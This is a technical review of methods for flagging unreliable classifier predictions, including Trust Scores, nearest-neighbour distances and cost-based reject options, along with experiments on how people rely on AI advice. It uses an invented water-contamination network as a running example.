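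The main assumption is that whenever a case is closer to one class's dense region than to another's by the margin γ, the closer class is also the more probable one. The striped data set in the previous section could break this assumption, because the nearest case there often belongs to the wrong stripe. Nobody can check the assumption for C, because there are no training samples nearby. The remaining assumptions are more technical. Each class needs a dense region with a reasonably smooth edge, most cases must lie on a smooth surface within the input space, and the share of noise must be smaller than α.

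Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where the classes overlap, and Trust Scores can be high there. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that the score can identify unreasonable decisions, but that the theorem doesn't guarantee the score can predict misclassification.

### Tests on small data sets

Jiang and colleagues tested the Trust Score on five public UCI data sets, each with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. They ranked the test cases by Trust Score and by confidence, then checked how often the classifier was right on the highest-ranked cases and wrong on the lowest-ranked ones. The Trust Score consistently did better than confidence. It also did better than a similar ratio that compared the two nearest classes without using the classifier's answer.

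The Trust Score's advantage shrank on a set of handwritten digits as the network was trained for longer and became more accurate. This makes sense because the Trust Score effectively compares the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. When the network is much more accurate than that classifier, more of their disagreements are mistakes by the nearest-neighbour classifier.

The most relevant independent test for small networks is less favourable to distance. In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) used ten chemical data sets of 186 to about 7,700 compounds. One of their classifiers was an ensemble of five ordinary feedforward networks. They ranked the compounds from the most reliable prediction of one class to the most reliable prediction of the other, then measured how often a compound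 of the first class ranked above one of the second.

For the networks, confidence did at least as well as every distance measure on all ten data sets. Averaged over the ten, confidence ranked 2nd of the 11 measures, and the best distance measure ranked between 6th and 7th. Confidence did better even when there were only nine inputs. On that set of 325 compounds, ranking by confidence gave 0.83 and ranking by the average distance to the five nearest neighbours gave 0.76.

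These plain distances ignore the neighbours' labels, so the result doesn't contradict the one for the Trust Score. Most of the data sets were also divided at random, so few test compounds would have been really unfamiliar. That favours confidence over distance, since a measure of unfamiliarity is less useful when few compounds are unfamiliar.

Plain distance can still be a useful filter. *Skin Doctor* (2019) describes a random forest that predicts whether a compound causes skin allergies. Its performance was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Keeping only compounds that closely resembled their five nearest training compounds raised this to 0.59 but left 28% of the test set. A looser limit excluded about 3% of compounds and hardly changed the overall figure, but performance on the excluded compounds was 0.2 or lower, which is close to guessing.

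### Tests on large image networks

Jiang and colleagues found that the Trust Score brought little or no improvement for convolutional networks that classify digits, house numbers and photographs in ten classes. They call the result with 100 classes essentially negative.

Two studies from 2026 measured the difference. Both report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

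Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested large networks on 77 sets of damaged or unusual pictures, where one might expect distance to help most. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network with 11 million weights on 45,000 ordinary photographs in ten classes, and the network was 92.9% accurate.

| Study | Network | Confidence | Distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
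| Gogulapati | ResNet-18 | 0.923 | 0.822 | 0.881 |
| Shin and Kim | ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.826 | 0.855 |
| Shin and Kim | ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.858 |
| Shin and Kim | EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.807 | 0.841 |

"Distance" means the Trust Score in Shin and Kim's rows and the distance to the centre of the predicted class in Gogulapati's.

In Gogulapati's experiment, adding distance made error detection worse. Of the 5,000 answers with the highest confidence, 8 were wrong. When a logistic regression combined confidence, distance and the entropy of the scores (how evenly they are spread over the classes), 34 of the safest 5,000 were wrong. With only 250 labelled images for setting a cutoff, confidence could guarantee an error rate below 5% on about 71% of the test images, while neither distance nor the combination could guarantee it on any.

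The rank correlation between distance and confidence was about 0.39, so distance carried some information that confidence didn't. Gogulapati suggests that this extra information may be mostly unrelated to errors. The way the signals were combined may also have lowered the AUROC, since giving distance no weight would have kept it at about 0.923. The logistic regression learned its weights from 1,000 images with only 76 errors. Gogulapati limits the conclusion to this simple distance, one data set and one training run, and notes that the Trust Score or nearest-neighbour distances might behave differently.

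Shin and Kim tested the Trust Score on five networks, and it matched or beat confidence in only 17 of 385 comparisons by AUROC. They argue that training already separates the classes in the last hidden layer, and that the output layer uses that separation. Comparing distances to two classes therefore mostly repeats what confidence already measures.

They got better results by measuring distance only in the directions that this comparison leaves out. They removed the 512 directions in which the hidden outputs vary most, then measured the distance to the 100th nearest correctly classified training case of the predicted class. The last column of the table shows this distance combined with confidence. The gain was largest for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence was worst at identifying errors, and almost zero for ViT-B/16. Samples A and E differ in a direction of the kind left out, but a small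 data set may not have 100 correctly classified cases in each class.

### Using the errors the network is known to make

Distance to the classes depends on the training labels but not on which cases the network has misclassified. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) compare the distance to correctly classified training cases with the distance to misclassified ones.

They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics. It implies that the best rule for accepting answers uses the ratio

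density of right answers at x / density of wrong answers at x.

A cutoff on the ratio of the density of correctly classified cases to that of wrongly classified ones accepts the fewest wrong answers of any rule that rejects the same share of right ones. Both densities can be estimated from nearest neighbours. If a new case is at distance u from the kth nearest correctly classified case and distance v from the kth nearest wrongly classified one, the ratio is roughly proportional to (v/u)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. Heng and Soh average log v − log u over the k nearest cases in each group.

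They tested this on a large image classifier called EVA, with a measure that is 0 for a perfect ordering of the answers and 1 for a random one. The measure was 0.264 for confidence, 0.282 for plain nearest-neighbour distance and 0.188 for the new difference. But it was lower still, at 0.172, for the gap between the two largest logits, and combining that gap with the distances lowered it only to 0.166. With two classes, the logit gap puts cases in the same order as confidence, so for a network like the water one, confidence is as strong a competitor to the distances as the logit gap is.

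The method also needs wrongly classified training cases, and a small network may have none. The example network classifies all four water samples correctly, so v doesn't exist. An engineer could train the network several times, leaving out part of the data each time, and record the errors on the cases left out, but there may still be too few errors. On another large model, adding distances brought practically no improvement when Heng and Soh had only about one labelled image for each of 1,000 classes.

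A more direct approach is to count how often the classifier was wrong on similar cases. Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson do this for random forests in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025). Each tree in a random forest leaves out some of the training cases, so the trees that didn't use a case can give a fair prediction for it. Two cases count as similar if they often end up in the same final branch of a tree.

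In tests on 72 data sets, none of which used neural networks, Rhodes and colleagues rejected the least trusted cases step by step and averaged the accuracy on the rest. Ranking cases by the error rate among similar cases gave an average accuracy of 0.932, practically the same as the 0.929 from ranking by the gap between the two highest class probabilities. A measure closer to the Trust Score, which compares similarity to one class with similarity to the others, reached 0.965, but an older version of the same idea had already reached 0.964.

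For a small network, the main problem with local error rates is that they are imprecise. If the network was wrong on four of B's ten nearest labelled samples, the rate is 40%, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from 17% to 69%. Using more neighbours narrows the interval but includes samples that are less like B.

### Requiring several kinds of support

A single number can hide a failure, as C's ratio of 1.4 does. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) check several conditions separately in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. The case must be close enough to training cases of the predicted class, clearly closer to them than to any other class, and surrounded mostly by cases of that class. It must also be closer to the centre of that class than to any other centre. The case is judged by its weakest result, so doing well on one check can't make up for failing another.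 B would fail because a clean sample is closer, and C because no training case is close.

Chen and colleagues combine these checks with a measure of how far a picture lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. They tested the method with a large pretrained network on pictures of birds, aircraft and everyday objects from classes it had not been trained on. The figures below show what share of the confidently misclassified pictures from these unknown classes each method still accepted when all methods rejected the same share of familiar pictures.

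| Pictures | Confidence | ViM | Separate checks | Familiar pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 26% | 25% | 20% | 41% |
| Aircraft | 33% | 10% | 7% | 70% |
| Everyday objects | 85% | 36% | 34% | 24% |

ViM, an existing method, also uses the distance outside the main directions, but gives a single number. It accounts for most of the improvement on aircraft and everyday objects. Rejecting 70% of familiar aircraft would also be impractical for many uses. The test provides little evidence about ordinary errors, because every unknown picture came from a new class.

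Kaur and colleagues also used the Trust Score, a distance-based measure, to adjust conformal prediction. They aimed for a 90% hit rate in every group of pictures with similar confidence and Trust Score. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the groups' hit rates differed from 90% by an average of 6.4 percentage points with the standard method and 4.4 points with the adjusted one. The average set grew from 4 labels to 22. With only two classes, larger sets mean that more cases are labeled "contaminated or clean".

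This comparison somewhat favours the adjustment, because it groups pictures by the same two measures that the adjustment uses. When Kaur and colleagues grouped pictures by true class instead, the gap still shrank on ImageNet, from 7.2 to 6.0 points, but stayed the same on one of the other three data sets and grew slightly on another. They warn that the method may not help where the Trust Score poorly predicts how far down the network ranked the true class.

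### When is distance worth adding?

Irrelevant inputs can change which training case is nearest, as in the previous section, and also push the Trust Score towards 1. Suppose two classes differ by 3 standard deviations on one input and not at all on the others, and all inputs are independent. With two inputs, cases of the same class are typically 2.0 apart and cases of different classes 3.6 apart. With 200 inputs, the distances are 20.0 and 20.2. Individual distances vary by about 1 by chance, which hides the 0.2 difference.

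The theory behind the Trust Score has the same problem. Halving the guaranteed error in locating a class's dense region takes at least 16 times as many training cases with two inputs, and about a trillion times as many with 20. Jiang and colleagues prove that this increase depends on the dimension of the surface near which the data lie, so 20 closely related measurements may behave more like two or three. That doesn't help if the inputs are independent.

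Distance is therefore most likely to help when a network has a few inputs, all plausibly related to the class and sensibly scaled, and when most new cases have several labelled cases near them. The water network meets these conditions. The evidence that the Trust Score helps in such cases comes mainly from Jiang and colleagues' five data sets, and Klingspohn and colleagues' results suggest that plain distance may not help much on familiar cases. Using distance to recognise cases like C is easier to justify, because the network's confidence can be highest where there are no data.

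An engineer can test whether the Trust Score adds information beyond confidence by comparing cases with similar confidence. In the invented water test, 170 samples had a confidence above 0.95, and five of those answers were wrong. If two of the five errors were among the 17 samples with the lowest Trust Scores, that would be weak evidence, since chance alone would put at least two there about 8% of the time. Three would be more convincing if the engineer had chosen the distance measure and the cutoff before looking at the errors, since chance would put at least three there less than 1% of the time.

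## Do people judge a model's output better when they see similar known cases?

A list of neighbours can prevent a mistake only if the person reading it notices the problem and overrules the network. Researchers have tested whether people do this by showing them a model's answers with different kinds of extra information and counting how often their final answers were right. Most of these experiments used random forests, large image networks or simulated AI, so they are better evidence about people than about small networks.

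People's overall accuracy can rise even if they get no better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a network is right on 80 of 100 water samples, and a technician accepts 70% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. With two classes, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so the technician is right on 56 + 6 = 62 samples. If a new display raises the acceptance rate to 90% for both right and wrong answers, the technician is right on 72 + 2 = 74 samples. The useful experiments therefore report results separately for right and wrong answers. Researchers call following a wrong answer overreliance.

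### Accuracy figures and confidence

In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues asked 272 people to judge whether someone in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice cases, participants judged 40 more for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right. Four of the five groups had help from a random forest that was 80% accurate. The researchers picked the 40 cases so that the forest was wrong on exactly eight.

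| What participants saw | Mean share right | Significantly better than no AI? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 | |
| The forest's answer | 0.790 | No |
| Its answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 0.796 | No |
| Its answer and its confidence | 0.825 | Yes |
| Its answer and its accuracy on similar people | 0.815 | Yes |

A share of 0.825 is 33 right answers out of 40, compared with about 31 for people without AI and 32 for the forest. Judging by the standard errors, showing confidence also had a small advantage over showing the answer alone, but showing accuracy on similar people had no clear advantage.

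The last group of participants saw only a percentage, without any similar people. To calculate it, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict where the forest would go wrong. The tree sorted people into 259 groups, and participants saw the forest's accuracy for the group containing the person they were judging, such as 82.5%. The data set covered almost 200,000 people, so each group had hundreds on average. An engineer with 200 labelled water samples couldn't calculate such a figure with any precision.

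The researchers chose eight cases that the forest got wrong. Its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both below 80% in four of these cases and both above 80% in the other four, so the two numbers could also mislead people. The next table compares the odds of following the forest with the odds for people who saw only its answer.

| Case | Confidence shown | Accuracy on similar people shown |
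|---|---|---|
| Forest right | 2.1 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| Forest wrong, number below 80% | 0.61 times as high | 0.55 times as high |
| Forest wrong, number above 80% | 2.8 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

People took a high value of either number as a reason to follow the forest and a low value as a reason to overrule it. This made their decisions worse when the forest was wrong but the number was high. The two groups did not differ significantly on either kind of mistake.

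*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion than the earlier paper. It recommends that medical software show accuracy on similar cases, and calls this especially valuable when the AI is "wrong but confident". The recommendation relies on a study with 272 participants and five conditions. This is almost certainly the earlier paper's experiment rather than a second one that confirms it, because the main results match and all four of the earlier authors are among the five on this paper.

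The earlier tables also do not fully support the claim about confident mistakes. People who saw the accuracy on similar people followed confident mistakes more often than people who saw only the answer. They followed these mistakes less often than people who saw the forest's confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

### When is confidence useful to people?

A confidence score helps people most when it separates right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

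On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. On another seven, it was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and its advice raised accuracy by only 2 points. The AI's low confidence led people to keep their own wrong answers when its advice was right, and its high confidence led them to give up right answers when its advice was wrong.

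Fregosi and colleagues call the first eight puzzles calibrated, and every confident answer among them was right. That is a much stricter standard than calibration in the usual sense, which still allows a network some confident wrong answers. People would probably follow many of those.

In two experiments reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), participants who saw a probability for each possible answer also left most of the AI's errors uncorrected. University students worked on ten visual puzzles or ten logic questions from a law school admission test, in groups of 20 that each saw a different kind of help. The AI was right on six of the ten in both experiments. Cohen and colleagues measured recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants rejected and replaced with the right one.

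People who saw the AI's probabilities had a recovery of 37.5% on the visual puzzles and 35.0% on the logic questions. The differences between kinds of help on the visual puzzles were not significant. On the logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answer had a lower recovery, 27.5%, but they followed 62.5% of its right answers, compared with 55.0% for people who saw probabilities. The probabilities therefore did not improve accuracy overall, with 47.0% of final answers right compared with 48.5% for the answer alone. One possible reason is that the AI often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

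People may also fail to use information in the probabilities. On the visual puzzles, participants who saw probabilities were right 60.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards that a program would have been right 69.5% of the time if it had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's two highest probabilities were far apart, and used the participant's answer otherwise. The rule may do less well with new people, because it was tested on existing answers.

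The format of the number can matter too. In a skin cancer screening task, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that people adjusted their reliance on the model better when they saw its calibrated uncertainty as a frequency, such as 8 out of 10. They also found that showing calibrated uncertainty was not enough by itself.

### When similar cases expose an error

When people see actual cases, they can judge for themselves whether the similarity is real, and they may see the model fail. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, with 26 participants who reasoned aloud as they worked. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

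Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with answers from a random forest that was right on ten of them. For eight of the cases, participants also saw the two nearest training cases, with their true labels and the forest's answers. For the other eight, they saw which features had pushed the forest towards its answer, such as a person's occupation or certain words in a biography.

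When the forest was right, participants gave the right final answer in 114 of 130 decisions with either kind of explanation. When the forest was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 34 of 78 decisions with neighbours but only 16 of 78 with features. Overall, participants were right about 71% of the time with neighbours, compared with 62.5% for the forest and about 60% for participants alone.

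The advantage came mainly from cases where the forest was also wrong about the neighbours. Adding up the results of both tasks for the 78 decisions in which participants saw neighbours and the forest was wrong gives these figures:

| Forest's answers on the two neighbours | Decisions | Participant right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |

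When the forest was wrong about both neighbours, people nearly always overruled it. In eight of those 23 decisions, the participant had also been wrong when working alone, and in seven of the eight they gave the right final answer. The forest never got both neighbours wrong in the 130 decisions where its own answer was right, so errors on both neighbours never gave a false alarm.

If a small network classifies all its training cases correctly, a display of similar training cases will never warn people with a wrong answer unless it shows answers from networks retrained without those cases.

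The experiment was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Talking aloud probably made them look at the neighbours more carefully than they otherwise would have. No group saw only the forest's answer, so the experiment shows that neighbours worked better than features, but not how much neighbours helped compared with the answer alone.

### When similar cases only persuade

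Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, included such a group, and their results are less encouraging. They asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 pictures, with a reference picture of each species. Participants gave an answer, saw an image classifier's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The classifier was right on seven of the 12 pictures. Some participants also saw the two most similar training pictures, without labels.

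| What participants saw | Switched to a right suggestion after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against a wrong suggestion | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41% | 89% | 66.9% |
| Suggestion with important regions highlighted | 33% | 84% | 65.5% |
| Suggestion with similar pictures | 49% | 79% | 65.4% |
| Suggestion with both | 50% | 73% | 63.4% |

Similar pictures seem to have made people more willing to accept any suggestion, right or wrong. The two groups that saw them kept significantly fewer of their correct first answers than the group that saw only the suggestion. They were also clearly more willing to accept correct suggestions than people who saw highlighted regions, but the difference from the suggestion-only group was less certain.

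In 10 of the 12 displays, both similar pictures showed the species the classifier had suggested, so they looked like support for the suggestion even when it was wrong. This resembles the last row of the previous table, where the forest was right about both neighbours and people rarely noticed that it was wrong about the new case.

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) gave physicians similarly one-sided examples in an experiment reported in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. Each of the 69 physicians read 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four kinds of help. One kind of help was the AI's diagnosis with four images that other physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis.

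On X-rays where the AI was right, physicians were right 45% of the time without AI, 64% with its diagnosis alone, 65% with a heat map of important regions, and 69% with the four examples. Each figure is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, so the five-point advantage of the examples over the diagnosis alone could easily be due to chance.

On X-rays where the AI was wrong, physicians were right 24% to 27% of the time in all four conditions, so the four examples didn't help here either. Solomon and colleagues suggest that physicians trusted the AI too much, but also note that these X-rays may have been harder. The second explanation fits the results better, since physicians who saw no AI diagnosis did just as badly.

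In a larger experiment, physicians did worse with similar images than with highlighted regions when the AI's advice was right. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI. Some advice came with a box around the suspicious area, and some with similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with similar images, a difference that could be due to chance.

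Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with a box. A box marks the suspicious area, whereas physicians shown a similar image have to find the area themselves. This advantage may not apply to a small network with two sensor readings, where there is no area to find.

### Which cases make a wrong answer look wrong?

The nearest cases aren't always the best ones for exposing an error. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. The 98 participants spoke English and were not expected to know the script. An image network had classified 36 digits, half of them wrongly. Participants saw each digit with three training images from the class the network had predicted, and rated from 1 to 5 how correct the prediction was. One group saw the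 images nearest to the digit by a network-based distance, and the other saw images chosen to be typical of the class.

| Measure | Typical images | Nearest images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of wrong predictions | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Mean rating of right predictions | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Predictions judged correctly | 70% | 65% |
| Time per digit | 12.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |

Typical images made people more doubtful of wrong predictions but not of right ones. When a network misclassifies an oddly written digit, the nearest images from the predicted class may be odd in the same way and make the mistake look reasonable. A typical image from that class makes the mismatch easier to see. The two groups found the images about equally helpful and trusted the network about equally.

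Comparing sample B with a typical contaminated sample would make its flag look doubtful, because the typical sample is much further from B than the nearest contaminated one is. But this comparison would also make many correct flags near the boundary look doubtful, because borderline samples differ from typical ones whatever their true class. This problem didn't appear with the digits, perhaps because most correctly classified digits look fairly typical.

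Leaving out the model's mistakes can also change the result. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found that showing people similar cases helped no more than showing them features. Wang and Yin showed only cases that the model had classified correctly, so participants never saw a misclassified case, the warning that worked best in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

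The five experiments with example cases made different comparisons, which explains part of the disagreement between them:

| Experiment | Cases shown | Compared with | Effect when the model was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two nearest, with true labels and the model's answers | Important features | None | More errors corrected |
| Casolin and colleagues | Two nearest, without labels | Answer alone | Possibly more acceptance | More errors followed |
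| Solomon and colleagues | Four with the predicted diagnosis | Answer alone | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| RSNA | Similar earlier images | Boxes around suspicious areas | Lower accuracy | No clear effect |
| Ford and Keane | Three typical of the predicted class | Three nearest of the predicted class | None | More doubt |

Only two of these experiments compared example cases with the model's answer alone, and neither found that the examples helped people reject wrong answers. In both, the examples mostly or always came from the class the model predicted. Similar cases seem most useful when they can contradict the model, either because their true labels differ from its answers or because they look different from the new case.

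That supports showing the nearest case of each class for a sample like B. But none of the five experiments tested that display with a small network, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

Experts also follow wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment did not test whether seeing similar known cases reduces this effect.

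*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises a skin-diagnosis study by Xu and colleagues in which experience also helped. Members of the public who saw explanations were more likely to follow the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The 2026 paper also reports that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

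The knowledge people need depends on the display. Anyone can see that a model was wrong about both neighbours without knowing much about incomes or biographies. This may be why the five least accurate participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment improved with neighbours, from 43.8% to 52.5%. Judging whether two birds belong to the same species takes more skill, and skill didn't always help. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, the effect of similar pictures on reliance appeared only among people who were good at the task. Casolin and colleagues also cite a study by Morrison and colleagues in which examples that fitted a wrong suggestion were especially likely to mislead bird experts.

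Experts can respond very differently to the same cases. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI and 15.7 days with a network's estimate. When they also saw parts of training images that the network had matched to the new image, the error was 14.3 days, but this further improvement could be due to chance. Their confidence rose slightly, but some did worse than with the estimate alone.

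Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who found the image parts helpful tended to improve, but with only ten people this is weak evidence. In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, seven of the 11 participants who preferred features to neighbours did better with neighbours. Asking staff which display they like is therefore a poor way to choose one. A water company would learn more by giving its technicians samples with known laboratory results and counting how many of the model's right answers they reject and how many of its wrong ones they accept.

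## Which cases should be inspected, and what should the inspection consist of?

A water company's technicians can't inspect every sample closely, so they need a rule for choosing which of the network's answers to check. Researchers call such a rule a reject option, because the classifier withholds its answer on some cases and passes them to a person. The standard version, published by C. K. Chow in 1970, compares the expected losses from accepting and rejecting an answer.

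### Setting the limits from costs

Suppose a missed contamination costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. An inspection costs 0.5 and always finds the right answer. If p is the probability that a sample is contaminated, the average costs are:

- passing the sample as clean: 10p
- flagging it as contaminated: 1 − p
- inspecting it: 0.5

Passing a sample is cheaper than inspecting it when 10p is below 0.5, which means p is below 0.05. Flagging is cheaper than inspecting when 1 − p is below 0.5, which means p is above 0.5. The company should therefore pass samples with p below 0.05, flag those with p above 0.5 and inspect the rest.

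This band is not centred on 0.5. A sample with a 55% chance of contamination falls outside it, because a false alarm costs little and flagging the sample therefore costs 0.45 on average, slightly less than inspecting it. A sample with a 10% chance of contamination falls inside the band, because passing it costs 1 on average, twice as much as inspecting it.

Inspection saves the most when passing and flagging a sample have the same expected cost, which happens at p = 1/11, or about 0.09. Either choice then costs 0.91, and inspecting saves 0.41. Technicians with time for only a few samples should start with those near p = 0.09, not 0.5. An inspection that cost more than 0.91 would never be worthwhile.

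The band is symmetric only if both mistakes cost the same. If each error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) is to reject when p is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the company would accept every answer with a confidence above 0.8, so it would need to know only which side of 0.8 the probability is on. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule for any number of classes and any costs, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected cost and reject it if that cost is higher than the cost of rejection.

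Costs can also differ between samples. Sample B, with a score of 0.550, came from a family's only well. If a false alarm there costs 2 instead of 1, the upper limit rises to 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. B is then inside the band, and inspecting it costs 0.4 less than flagging it.

### When the scores are wrong

Chow's rule uses the true probability, but the company has only the network's score. In the invented test of 200 samples, the network was overconfident and needed a temperature of about 1.6. A sample with a score of 0.04 has a logit of −3.18. Dividing that by 1.6 gives −1.99, which corresponds to a score of 0.12. Using the original score, the company would pass this sample at an apparent cost of 0.4, but the average cost would be 1.2, more than twice the cost of an inspection.

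To pass only samples with a probability below 0.05, the company would have to lower its limit on the uncorrected score to about 0.009. The upper limit of 0.5 would not change, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. Overconfidence therefore causes problems at the lower limit, where mistakes are most expensive.

Relying on uncorrected scores also causes a problem when the mix of samples is different. In the region where only 5% of samples are contaminated, the corrected scores were 0.28 for sample A and 0.06 for sample B. With a false alarm cost of 1, the company should inspect both. If it used the uncorrected scores of 0.881 and 0.550, it would flag both instead, at an average cost of 0.72 for A and 0.94 for B.

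*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain large errors, and proposed a separate limit for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues also consider the rule inappropriate for estimated scores. An engineer who still wants to use it should first recalibrate the scores, or choose the limits that give the lowest total cost on labelled cases.

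### How many errors remain?

Coverage is the share of answers that the company accepts without inspection. Lower coverage usually leaves fewer errors among the accepted answers, but each further inspection tends to find less. In the 200-sample test, assuming perfect inspections, the results would be:

| Samples inspected | Coverage | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate among accepted answers |
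|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 16 | 8.0% |
| 20 with confidence below 0.65 | 90% | 9 | 7 | 3.9% |
| 30 with confidence below 0.95 | 85% | 11 | 5 | 2.9% |

Technicians find nearly one error for every two samples in the first 20 inspections, and one for every five in the next ten. After that, they would need to inspect 34 samples to find each error.

*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* describes the same trade-off with a much larger system, using 2,652 breast X-rays, 653 of which showed cancer. The AI scored each one from 1 to 10. Reporting every X-ray that scored 5 or lower as normal would have cut the radiologists' reading by 47% but missed 7% of the cancers. Lowering the limit to 2 would have cut their reading by 17% and missed 1%.

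Counting errors ignores their cost. The seven remaining errors in the water test would cost 7 if they were all false alarms and 70 if they were all missed contaminations. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, therefore start from the total:

average cost = coverage × average cost of an accepted answer + (1 − coverage) × cost of an inspection.

With 20 inspections, this is between 0.085 and 0.40 per sample, depending on which kind of error remains.

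Many studies instead report the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all levels of coverage. This measure depends only on the order of the cases, so doubling every logit would not change it, even though a company with fixed limits would then pass and flag different samples. Estienne and colleagues call this a major flaw. Their alternative assumes that the user applies Chow's rule to the scores, and averages the resulting cost over a range of inspection costs.

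A setting called n determines how heavily their measure penalises confident mistakes. With two classes, both types of error treated as equally serious, and n = 1, the measure equals four times the squared error. A wrong answer with sample C's extreme confidence then gets a penalty of 4, compared with about 37 when n = 0. They recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

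### Which samples belong in the queue?

Sample C has a score of almost 1, so limits on the score would never send it to a technician. The queue should therefore also include every sample that fails the novelty check, whatever its score. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes this kind of referral in medical imaging, where checking a small number of unfamiliar cases by hand is typically manageable.

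Some confident errors have ordinary readings, so the company should also inspect a random sample of the confident answers. This is a poor way to catch individual errors. If 2.9% of these answers are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain no errors more than half the time. But it can reveal a large rise in the error rate. If a new pollutant raised the rate to 20%, the sample would contain at least one error 99% of the time.

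Five random checks a week make 260 a year. If the network were wrong on eight of those, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate would be 1.6% to 6.0%. It makes sense to draw more of the checks from samples that the network passed as clean, since errors there cost ten times as much.

Mixing in confident answers also makes it harder for technicians to guess, before they look at a sample, whether the network was unsure about it. If the queue held only samples with doubtful scores, they could assume it was unsure about every one.

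### Referral in medical screening

The best-documented referral systems use large image networks, so they show how referral can work but not how well it would work with a small network.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a 2025 study by Verboom and colleagues in which an AI decided alone only when its prediction was certain. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The researchers used half of 41,469 past examinations from the Netherlands to set the limits and the other half to test them.

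The AI decided 38% of the examinations alone. The combined system found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women for further tests per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for the usual double reading. The AI separated cancers from normal cases better when its predictions were certain (AUROC 0.96) than when they were uncertain (0.87). But its sensitivity on the certain cases was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. The AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls, and Verboom notes that most women prefer to have at least one radiologist look at their mammogram.

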